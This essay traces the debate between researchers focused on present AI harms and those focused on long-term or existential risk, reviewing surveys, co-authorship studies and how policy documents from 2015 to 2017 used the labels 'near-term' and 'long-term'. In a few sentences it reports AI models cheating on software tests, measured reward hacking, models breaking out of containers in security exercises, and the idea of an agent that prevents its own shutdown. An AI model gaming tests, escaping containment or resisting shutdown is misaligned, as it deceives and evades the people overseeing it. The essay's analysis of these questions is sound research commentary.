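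On 7 July Crawford and Meredith Whittaker of Google chaired AI Now, the New York symposium in the White House's series of workshops. The last words of its full title were "in the Near-Term". In *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016), New York University's law school described a discussion of decisions that people would have to make in the next five to ten years, on social inequality, health, labour and ethics. Crawford called these "the structural issues of the present". The critics had therefore adopted a time label too, although inequality is hardly a subject that expires after ten years. (The symposium gave its name to the AI Now Institute, where Raji and Dobbe worked when they criticised "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".)

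Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo had helped to organise the White House workshops. In October 2016, in the same week as the main White House report, they published *There is a blind spot in AI research* in *Nature*. They pointed out that hospitals and courts already used AI systems, yet researchers had no agreed way to measure how those systems affected people over time.

One of Crawford and Calo's examples is a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It usually worked well, but it told doctors to send home patients with asthma, which makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital automatically sent such patients to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who had needed further care, and the program learned to treat them as low-risk. Amodei and colleagues would have called this an accident caused by badly chosen data. Crawford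 and Calo also wanted somebody to examine the hospital guidelines and insurance policies that had shaped the records.

Crawford and Calo reviewed three existing ways of responding to problems with AI systems. Companies could fix a system after complaints, but by then they had already tried it out on the public. Designers could ask future users about their values, but this usually assumed that someone would build the system, so it gave little help in deciding whether to build it. Philosophers and commentators could use thought experiments, such as asking whom a self-driving car should hit when it cannot avoid everyone, but that question leaves out whether the money would be better spent on public transport. Crawford and Calo also counted stories about superintelligence among these thought experiments.

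Crawford and Calo proposed a fourth approach, "social-systems analysis", which considers everyone a system affects, from its design to its regulation. Police in Chicago, for example, used software to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study found that the software made those people more likely to be targets of police attention without reducing crime. Crawford and Calo wanted analysts to consult the affected neighbourhoods and to ask whether the police were using similar software to identify officers likely to commit misconduct.

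The article opens with the claim that fears about the future are distracting researchers, but its detailed argument is milder. Crawford and Calo call thought experiments valuable but insufficient, even when combined with the other two approaches. They ask governments, foundations and companies to invest much more in social-systems analysis, but don't ask anyone to stop studying superintelligence.

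### Do stories about extinction make people care less about bias?

The objection is right only if talk of existential risk causes something that takes attention or money away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, considers several ways this might happen, including that such talk increases hype and investment in AI. But ChatGPT's success explains the investment more simply, and may also explain the growth in warnings. More investment also wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from dealing with present harms. The analysis finds more cause for concern in technology executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves.

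In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the most direct version of the criticism, that frightening stories about the future make the public less concerned about AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

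Reading about existential risk had the following effects on people's ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Experiment | Participants | Rating of immediate harms | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 |
| May 2024 | Same people | Impact (1–10) | −0.42 |
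| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Capability (1–5) | +0.12 |
| June 2024 | Same people | Likelihood (1–10) | +0.07 |
| June 2024 | Same people | Impact (1–10) | +0.11 |

Only one of these changes supports the distraction claim. In May, people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance, so they adjusted their results. After the adjustment, the fall in May just missed the threshold. In the larger June experiment, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction and too small to distinguish from zero.

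The clearest result, an unsurprising one, was that headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Participants still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. The title slightly overstates the results, since Hoes and Gilardi conclude in the text only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. But a large effect on public opinion would probably have shown up in samples of this size.

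A more important limitation of the ratings is that a participant can give both kinds of risk nine out of ten, whereas a foundation that spends its whole budget on one has nothing left for the other. Crawford and Calo were also worried about researchers and their funders, but Hoes and Gilardi studied members of the public.

### How far apart are the two groups of researchers?

Two recent studies look at groups closer to the people Crawford and Calo had in mind. Both compare AI safety, which grew partly out of "Concrete Problems" and Bostrom's work, with AI ethics, which studies fairness, accountability and other effects of systems in use.

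Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined co-authorship among safety and ethics researchers. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on safety or ethics among about 102,000 from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped co-authorship links between the 4,564 researchers who had written at least two of those papers. By their measure, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. Chains of up to five co-authors connected 16.9 per cent of the possible pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent when they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random.

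They also emphasise how few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. With random labels the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of the dependence on a few prolific people would exist in any network of this shape. Slightly more than half of the 4,564 authors in their data had published work that matched keywords from both fields, which fits poorly with the idea of two closed camps.

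Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety. They had a language model score how seriously each paper discussed the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Of the papers they could score, 95.4 per cent hardly did either. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never mentioned the other field.

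Only 32 papers, fewer than one in a hundred, confronted the other field and rejected its perspective, and 26 of those were ethics papers. Some made Crawford's argument that a focus on future threats obscures present harm. The scores involve a good deal of judgement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers, and at first their scores agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement became substantial only after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores.

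Neither study shows that long-term worry caused the separation. A paper on making image recognition more reliable may ignore fairness because its authors are specialists. Neither study compares safety and ethics with other pairs of neighbouring fields. If safety had drawn researchers away from ethics, one might expect far fewer papers on ethics than on safety, but Roytburg and Miller found 2,959 purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety. That comparison is only suggestive, because two of their 12 conferences specialise in ethics.

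### Money and political attention

This evidence can't settle whether long-term worry has taken funding or political attention from present harms. The survey participants weren't deciding on grants or laws, and a list of co-authors doesn't show who funded the work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study funding, which they suggest may be the main cause of the hostility. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence about individuals that leaves the question open for institutions. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

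To measure any diversion of money, researchers would need to know how funders would otherwise have spent it. Musk pledged $10 million in 2015 because he was worried about AI safety. If he would otherwise have spent it on cars and rockets, his pledge took no money from research on bias. A government agency with a fixed budget for the social effects of AI is different, because a grant for one subject leaves less money for the others. Crawford was right that the warnings had attracted millions of dollars, but that could be true whether or not the money would otherwise have gone to other AI research.

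The White House report published in the same week as Crawford and Calo's article is evidence against their claim about political attention. In it, officials gave superintelligence about a page, advised that it should have little effect on current policy, and discussed fairness and safety in the same chapter.

The objection had more force by 2023. According to *Big bang, low bar*, a defence of taking existential risk seriously, the subject had by then reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament, and the British government held an AI Safety Summit that November. Nature's editors, seven years after publishing Crawford and Calo, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Existential risk had clearly gained political attention, but nobody has measured well whether present harms lost any. They could also have gained some, since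 a minister who becomes interested in AI because of extinction may end up hearing about bias too.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, the chief scientist at Baidu, had a more practical complaint. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from February 2015, he said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said people might colonise Mars in a few hundred years, and overcrowding and pollution might then kill many of them, but nobody could do anything productive about it now.

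Ng saw no realistic path from the software he was building to machines that turned on people. He thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms. Programs that translated between English and Chinese had trained on nearly all the parallel texts in the world, yet still translated worse than people who had seen a tiny fraction of that text. He was more concerned about jobs, which he expected machines to take faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers.

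Ng repeated the comparison for years, with variations. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) quotes him as saying that he didn't object to committees that studied the danger, "but I don't want to be on it". This is a much weaker position than Crawford's, since it allows other people to do the work. But in an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), Ng said that hype about evil AI was being used to "whitewash" the more serious problem of lost jobs, which brought him closer to the distraction objection.

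The comparison with Mars implies both that the danger is hundreds of years away and that nobody knows how to work on it. Stuart Russell, who had led the writing of the 2015 list, mainly answered the first claim. Russell (2019) argued in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that when to start depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid that would hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act.

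Russell also thought Ng had chosen the wrong comparison. Nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments were spending huge sums to make AI more capable. A closer parallel would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

The asteroid comparison is a good answer on timing but a weaker one on whether early work is useful. Engineers who knew an asteroid's orbit and size could start designing something to deflect it. In 2015 nobody knew what a very capable AI would look like, which was why Ng thought the work unproductive. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) was a better reply because it proposed experiments that researchers could run on existing programs. AI models have since started to cheat on their tasks often enough for testers to measure it, so researchers now have plenty to work on. Ng could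 still say that some of the early research was premature in 2015, such as work on whether a self-improving machine can prove its successor safe.

### Etzioni asks the experts

Oren Etzioni, the AI researcher who had told Khatchadourian that the disagreement was largely about time scales, tried to settle part of it with an anonymous one-question survey. In March 2016 the AAAI sent it on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers honoured for long and significant contributions to the field. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it.

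AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that, of the 80 people who answered, nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent more than 25 years and 25 per cent never. Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review in September 2016. He combined the last two groups and described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so 92.5 per cent of the respondents appeared to agree with him.

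Russell had answered "more than 25 years" to Etzioni's survey, but he disagreed with Etzioni's conclusion. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) complained that Etzioni had asked only about dates and then drawn a conclusion about danger. Bostrom had argued that superintelligent machines could do enormous harm and that people needed to prepare well in advance. He had written that it was "no part of the argument in this book" that a big breakthrough was close. Most experts also expected the worst effects of climate change to be more than 25 years away, and nobody thought that was a reason to ignore it.

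Dafoe and Russell noted that the same results could have carried the headline that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. That headline would also have been a little unfair, because expecting something to happen eventually is weaker than thinking it inevitable. But Etzioni's top category was almost useless for this argument, because it included both someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 and someone who, like Ng, thought it might take a thousand years.

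Even the few respondents who expected superintelligence sooner matter if Russell was right about preparation. If making such a machine safe would take 25 years of research, then 6 of the 80 respondents expected one to arrive before a project started that day could finish. That makes the result a strange one to cite as reassurance, though it is debatable whether a 7.5 per cent minority of specialists justifies starting at once.

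Bostrom and a colleague had asked researchers directly about danger. Dafoe and Russell report that more than half of the respondents among the 100 most cited AI researchers saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity, but they don't mention that only 29 of the 100 had replied. People who worry about a subject may be more willing to answer questions about it, so this survey is also weak evidence of what the field as a whole believed.

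In a conciliatory response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He maintained that claims about the risk should rest on data and said that time would tell. In an interview with Inverse, he had also called it reasonable to think about malevolent AI over 50 or 100 years, as long as nobody presented it as urgent. By the end of 2016, Etzioni and his critics agreed that superintelligence was probably not imminent and that some concern about it was legitimate, but they still disagreed about how much anyone should do before it looked close.

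### "Presentists" and "futurists"

Some writers thought arguments like these wasted the time of people who mostly wanted the same things. Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz had already tried a less divisive arrangement in 2015. They sorted near-term risks by type, but they still discussed superintelligence separately and ranked it below the others, so their arrangement made the division less sharp but didn't remove it.

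Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, proposed a more thorough reconciliation in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (Baum 2016). He described one group of experts who wanted action against superintelligence even though it might be centuries away, and another who dismissed the fear as premature. He argued that people need not choose between the two groups, because some actions would help with both short-term and long-term threats.

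Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the groups "presentists" and "futurists". He suggested that they should stop arguing about which kind of AI deserved attention, and that a different division mattered more. An "intellectualist" faction develops AI because the problems are interesting, and a "societalist" faction develops it to benefit society. On this view, Crawford and Bostrom are on the same side, and both should try to persuade researchers who have no interest in any of AI's consequences.

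The proposal is appealing, and it fits the behaviour of some researchers in 2015 who saw all talk of risk as an attack on their field. But it assumes that people who care about society can easily agree on what would benefit it. Crawford's objection was partly about whose interests counted, and two "societalists" sharing a research budget could still disagree about whether to spend it on short-term or long-term risks.

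Baum's names also leave the line between the two groups ambiguous. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, on its page about the paper, defines near-term AI by date, as AI that already exists or that people could build within a few years, but it defines long-term AI mainly by ability, as AI that could equal or exceed human thinking. If researchers came within a few years of building human-level AI, presentists and futurists would be studying the same AI. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone later examined such ambiguities at length.

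Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, called the divide a mistake in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They described two "seemingly separate" communities, one working on immediate challenges such as privacy and biased algorithms, and the other on less certain ones such as AI with broad superhuman abilities. They argued that the issues are connected in many ways, and that each community has good reasons to take the other's work seriously. Cambridge was a natural place for this argument because it was home to CSER, and several people there had just worked with security specialists on the malicious use report.

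One possible connection is that present harms could make later catastrophes more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing AI systems may worsen other dangers to humanity's survival through their social and political effects. AI would then contribute to existential risk even if nobody ever built a general AI. This argument gives people who worry about extinction a reason to care about present harms. It offers less to someone like Crawford, who already thought those harms serious in themselves and may not welcome having to justify concern about them by their effect on the distant future. The paper anticipates this to some extent, describing the added danger as "over and above" what people already suffer.

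Safety and fairness researchers have more practical common ground when a fix for one problem causes the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for making language models less toxic also biased them against marginalised groups. A safety team that tested only for toxicity would consider such a model improved, while a fairness team would see the bias but might not know its cause. Roytburg and Miller propose shared tests for this reason. A model would have to both resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and treat different groups fairly, so developers could not use success on one measure to hide failure on the other.

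In 2016, Amodei and colleagues hoped that technical work on existing systems would be useful whether people worried about the short term or the long term. It may well be, but researchers who combine safety and ethics have so far mostly discussed values instead of doing this kind of engineering. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 59 papers that seriously brought the two fields together. Many were about whose values an AI system should follow, and none dealt with making systems robust against attack, although about a fifth of the papers that stayed within one field did.

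## Did the documents mean the same thing by "long-term"?

People on both sides of these arguments rarely stopped to define "near-term" or "long-term". Carina Prunkl, of Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Jess Whittlestone, of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, thought this caused some of the confusion. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that the two labels mix up four scales:

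- **Capability:** whether a concern involves the AI systems of today or much more advanced ones.
- **Impact:** whether the effects on society come immediately or much further into the future.
- **Certainty:** whether people understand the problem fairly well or have to speculate about it.
- **Extremity:** whether researchers look at effects of every size or give priority to very large ones.

A concern can fall anywhere along each scale. Capability and impact are both about time, so "long-term" could refer to either. Certainty and extremity are more like reasons for choosing one subject over another.

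Some definitions used different criteria for near-term and long-term issues. In 2017 Miles Brundage, who later led the report on malicious use, defined near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term ones by how advanced the AI is. A problem that existing software will cause in 2040 fits neither definition, because nobody is grappling with it yet and it doesn't need advanced AI.

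Prunkl and Whittlestone took their sample definitions from five works published between 2017 and 2019. The evidence is weakest for extremity, which appears in only one of the definitions they found, a phrase about existential risks with no near-term counterpart. They also cite Open Philanthropy and Allan Dafoe, who both openly prioritized larger effects.

### The four scales in the five documents

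All four scales also appear in the documents of 2015 to 2017, as the phrases below show. The phrases from the 2015 list and the Asilomar principles come from the long-term parts of those documents.

| Document | Capability | Timing | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues, 2015 | "surpass human performance in most cognitive tasks" | "foreseeable future" | "non-negligible probability" | "major impact on society" |
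| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | "modern machine learning systems" | "both short- and long-term" | "more difficult to gauge" (larger accidents) | "small-scale accidents" and "larger accidents" |
| AI100, 2016 | "specialized to accomplish particular tasks" | "between now and 2030" | "likely influences" | "everyday lives" |
| National Science and Technology Council, 2016 | "super-intelligent General AI" | "at least decades" | "speculative" | "less extreme risks" (those of 2016) |
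| Asilomar principles, 2017 | "future AI capabilities" | "history of life on Earth" | "avoid strong assumptions" | "catastrophic or existential risks" |

A phrase in the table shows only that the writers had a scale in mind, and they did not all use the same scale to separate short-term from long-term research. Russell and colleagues divided their list by capability, and the AI100 panel set a cutoff date. The Asilomar organisers probably grouped five principles together because they depended on a disputed premise, which is closest to a division by certainty. Amodei and colleagues did not divide their work by any of the four scales.

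The timing column is the weakest. "Foreseeable future" and "at least decades" refer to when very capable AI might arrive, which is not quite the same as when people would feel its effects. The Asilomar phrase suggests that the effects would last but does not indicate when they would begin.

Of the five documents, only the White House report combines all four scales in one paragraph. The National Science and Technology Council began with "long-term concerns" about superintelligent machines, called the risks "speculative", and advised the government to start with "less extreme risks already seen today". This advice makes sense if distant risks are also the extreme, uncertain ones that require very capable machines. It doesn't cover extreme risks from existing technology, such as autonomous weapons accidentally starting a war.

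If somebody built a general AI in 2029, its dangers would still belong in the long-term half of the 2015 list, because that half is about what machines can do. They would also fall within the AI100 panel's horizon. The White House would lose its main reason for giving them so little weight, while "Concrete Problems" and the Asilomar principles would need no change.

Some forecasts put general AI at around 2030, the last year the AI100 panel considered. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, cites forecasts of 2026 at the earliest for systems that could do much of the mental work people do at a computer. It cites a forecast of 2030 for a "strong" form, which includes robots that could assemble a car from written instructions.

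The documents also used "long-term" to describe things other than risks, and many of these uses had nothing to do with superintelligence. The AI100 committee called its own project a "long-term investigation", and the panel found it reassuring that no machine had "long-term goals" of its own. White House officials mostly applied the word to research that would take years to produce results.

### Five concerns, five documents

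The differences are easier to see by following particular concerns from one document to the next.

| Concern | 2015 list | "Concrete Problems" | AI100 | White House reports | Asilomar principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Short-term | Left to others | Up to 2030 | "Short term", but with a 20-year view | Not named |
| Autonomous weapons | Short-term | Left to others | Left out | A present policy question | "Ethics and values" |
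| Unfair treatment of groups | Short-term, as unequal incomes | Left to others | Up to 2030 | A present problem | Not named |
| Misstated objectives | Both halves | Central, with no date | Not a main difficulty | No date, but one remedy is long-term | "Ethics and values" |
| Loss of control | Both halves | Brief, with no date | No "imminent threat" | Present and long-term | "Ethics and values" and "longer-term issues" |

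White House officials put job loss under both labels, though it seems the most stable of the five. The National Science and Technology Council called the automation of new tasks AI's "central economic effect in the short term". Elsewhere in the same report, it noted that the State Department was watching AI's impact on "long-term employment trends". In its report on the economy that December, the White House expected machines to outperform people at more and more tasks over the next 20 years. That is a long period for a problem labeled short-term, and officials thought general AI very unlikely within the same period. The Asilomar principles call for prosperity to be shared widely but do not mention jobs.

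Autonomous weapons show that a danger labeled near-term could still be a large one. Russell and colleagues put them in the short-term half, but asked whether they might make governments more willing to fight or lead to "accidental" wars, and how armies could keep a particular person responsible for what such a weapon does. The National Science and Technology Council described weapons with some autonomy as decades old. A 2012 Pentagon directive already required senior officials to review any weapon that would choose and attack targets by itself, before development and again before use. The AI100 panel left the subject out. The Asilomar principles included one against an arms race in autonomous weapons, under "Ethics and Values".

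The documents differ most on unfair treatment. Russell and colleagues mentioned race, class and gender only in a question about unequal incomes, and did not ask whether a program might treat people differently because of their race or sex. A year and a half later, the National Science and Technology Council gave the subject several pages. It discussed evidence from the news organisation ProPublica that a commercial program used by some judges produced racially biased risk scores. It also explained that a model can be less accurate for a minority because it has fewer examples of that group to learn from, even when the data represent the population correctly.

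The council linked this to who was building AI. Women made up only 13.7 per cent of participants at one of the largest AI conferences in 2015, and people who commented on the government's plans thought a more varied workforce would notice more kinds of bias.

Three months later, none of the 23 Asilomar principles mentioned bias or discrimination. The closest was the principle that AI should be compatible with human dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity. The subject was not obscure by then, so neither the state of the technology nor any of the four scales can explain its absence. More likely, it reflects who attended and what they had come to discuss.

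The documents did not consistently classify misstated objectives as a short-term or long-term problem. Russell and colleagues split them between the two halves of their list and explained that such failures could do more harm as systems became more powerful, while "Concrete Problems" treated them as one problem. The National Science and Technology Council's Strategic Plan listed "goal misspecification" among the ordinary safety challenges of AI, next to complicated surroundings and unpredictable users, without giving it a time frame. But it put one of the best-known remedies, value learning, in which a system works out what its users want, under long-term safety.

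Loss of control is the concern most people associate with "long-term", yet every document except AI100 also treats some form of control as a present matter. In the short-term half of the 2015 list, control means that a driver or soldier can take over from a machine. Amodei and colleagues, while discussing side effects, mentioned the problem of an agent that stops people from shutting it down and called it interesting in its own right. The National Science and Technology Council wrote that nobody should deploy a system without good reason to think it safe and controllable, a rule that applied to the drones and cars of 2016.

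### Lasting effects of present systems

Current software can have consequences that last for decades, and these don't clearly fit into either the near-term or the long-term category. Prunkl and Whittlestone asked whether the injustices of existing algorithms might make inequality permanently worse. They also asked what would happen to privacy as people got used to programs that need large amounts of personal data.

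The White House report describes a mechanism that could make such effects last. If a firm trains a hiring program on its past decisions, the program may favor applicants who resemble the existing staff. Suppose a firm has 100 employees, 20 of them women, and equally good men and women apply in equal numbers. Each year a tenth of the men and a tenth of the women leave, and the firm hires ten people. A program that copies the present staff will choose two women and eight men, replacing those who left. After ten years the firm will still have 20 women, whereas it would have about 40 if it had hired five women and five men each year.

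The program in this example never becomes more capable, and each decision takes effect at once. It is a near-term concern on the capability scale, but the damage builds up for as long as the firm uses the program. The damage would also continue after the firm stopped using it, because even fair hiring would take ten years to raise the number of women from 20 to 40.

The AI100 panel did notice this kind of effect, writing in its summary that the choices designers and policymakers were about to make would probably have "long-lasting influences" on how AI developed. But the panel was describing a city in 2030, so it had little reason to trace those influences further.

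Prunkl and Whittlestone also plotted research groups on a chart of capability against impact. They placed the AI Now Institute in the corner for immediate effects of present systems. They placed Dafoe's centre in Oxford under long-term effects, across the whole range of capability, which fits his decision to select risks by how extreme they are. They put most of their own work under longer-term effects of nearer systems, an area they thought other researchers had neglected. They therefore had some interest in a chart that drew attention to it, but the hiring example suggests that they were right.

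### The years before general AI

The other gap is between short-term and long-term research. Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted more work on what particular industries might look like in five to ten years, and on systems well beyond today's but nowhere near general AI. They found few people working on either, apart from a project by Edward Parson and three colleagues that had deliberately chosen the "intermediate" scale.

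The five documents mostly skip these systems. Russell and colleagues went from self-driving cars to machines that outperform people at most mental tasks. The AI100 panel covered the middle years but expected AI to remain specialised throughout. "Concrete Problems" comes closest to describing intermediate systems, because Amodei and colleagues expected risks to grow gradually as systems became more independent. The White House meant its milestones to show how far AI had progressed, but officials did not plan what to do between them.

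By 2026 most of the interesting problems were in this gap. Language models could write software and cheat on tests of it, but they still could not do physical chores such as laundry. Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems during security exercises, and the "containers" meant to prevent this were in the long-term half of the 2015 list. Anyone who had put off that half until general AI was close would have started too late to prevent these break-ins.

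### Is the simple label good enough?

If each of the four scales had only two values, there would be 16 possible combinations, and "near-term" and "long-term" would name two of them. The labels could still work well if nearly all real concerns matched one of those two combinations.

Prunkl and Whittlestone conceded that the scales are not independent, since studying very large effects may require more speculation. Capability and certainty are linked even more closely, because nobody can observe what a machine does before it exists.

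Of the five concerns, the labels are accurate mainly for loss of control and unfair treatment. Loss of control to a superintelligent machine, as people saw it in 2016, was long-term on every scale. Unfair treatment is near-term on most scales, though its effects can last. Job loss and autonomous weapons involve existing technology but could have extreme results, and misstated objectives can arise at any level of capability. A different choice of concerns would give a different tally.

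The scales also match less closely than they did in 2016. Reward hacking was fairly speculative then, but ten years later testers were publishing rates for it, so it had become much more certain before anyone built a general AI. Capability and timing matched as long as most specialists thought general AI was decades away. If the forecasts of 2030 or earlier are right, the most capable systems in the 2015 list are now a near-term concern by date.

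Four scales may not be enough either. Capability alone covers at least three things: how skilled a system is, how many kinds of task it can do, and how far it acts without supervision. Daniel Weld drew this distinction when he compared AlphaGo with the trading program that lost $440 million. Splitting capability in three would be more accurate, but six scales would be of little use in conversation.

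Adding more scales would not end the disagreement about priorities either. Two people can agree on how certain and how extreme a danger is but disagree about whether they owe more to people alive now than to people in the future. Someone who believes in helping the worst-off first may work on global fairness regardless of where superintelligence falls on those scales.

Prunkl and Whittlestone asked researchers to specify whether "long-term" referred to effects or to capabilities, and to state the assumptions behind their choice of subject. They did not ask researchers to give up the two labels. They praised Dafoe for stating his focus on extreme risks, though they thought he could have explained it further. Their request seems reasonable, since meeting it would usually take one extra sentence.

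Later writers have revised the division in different ways. "Now, Later, and Lasting", a 2024 article by AI100's leaders, adds a third category close to the one Prunkl and Whittlestone had found missing.

The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a foreign policy think tank, distinguished AI problems mainly by how certain they were. It advised leaders to concentrate on AI's more gradual problems to avoid diverting resources from "more certain AI challenges". It argued that nobody can prove or disprove that superintelligence will exist, and compared this with predicting whether China will invade Taiwan. The comparison weakens the advice, because governments spend heavily on preparing for wars that may never happen. But the Carnegie Endowment added that leaders are much worse at judging claims about AI, which are heavily hyped.

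Brookings, another think tank, kept both labels in an article written after the Paris AI summit of 2025. It quotes a 2014 line by Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two other scientists, who wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it and its long-term impact on whether anyone can. This test is clearer than most, but it gives no date. Brookings also wanted policymakers to spend most of their time on "more urgent" risks, and whether loss of control is less urgent than other risks depends on when it might happen.
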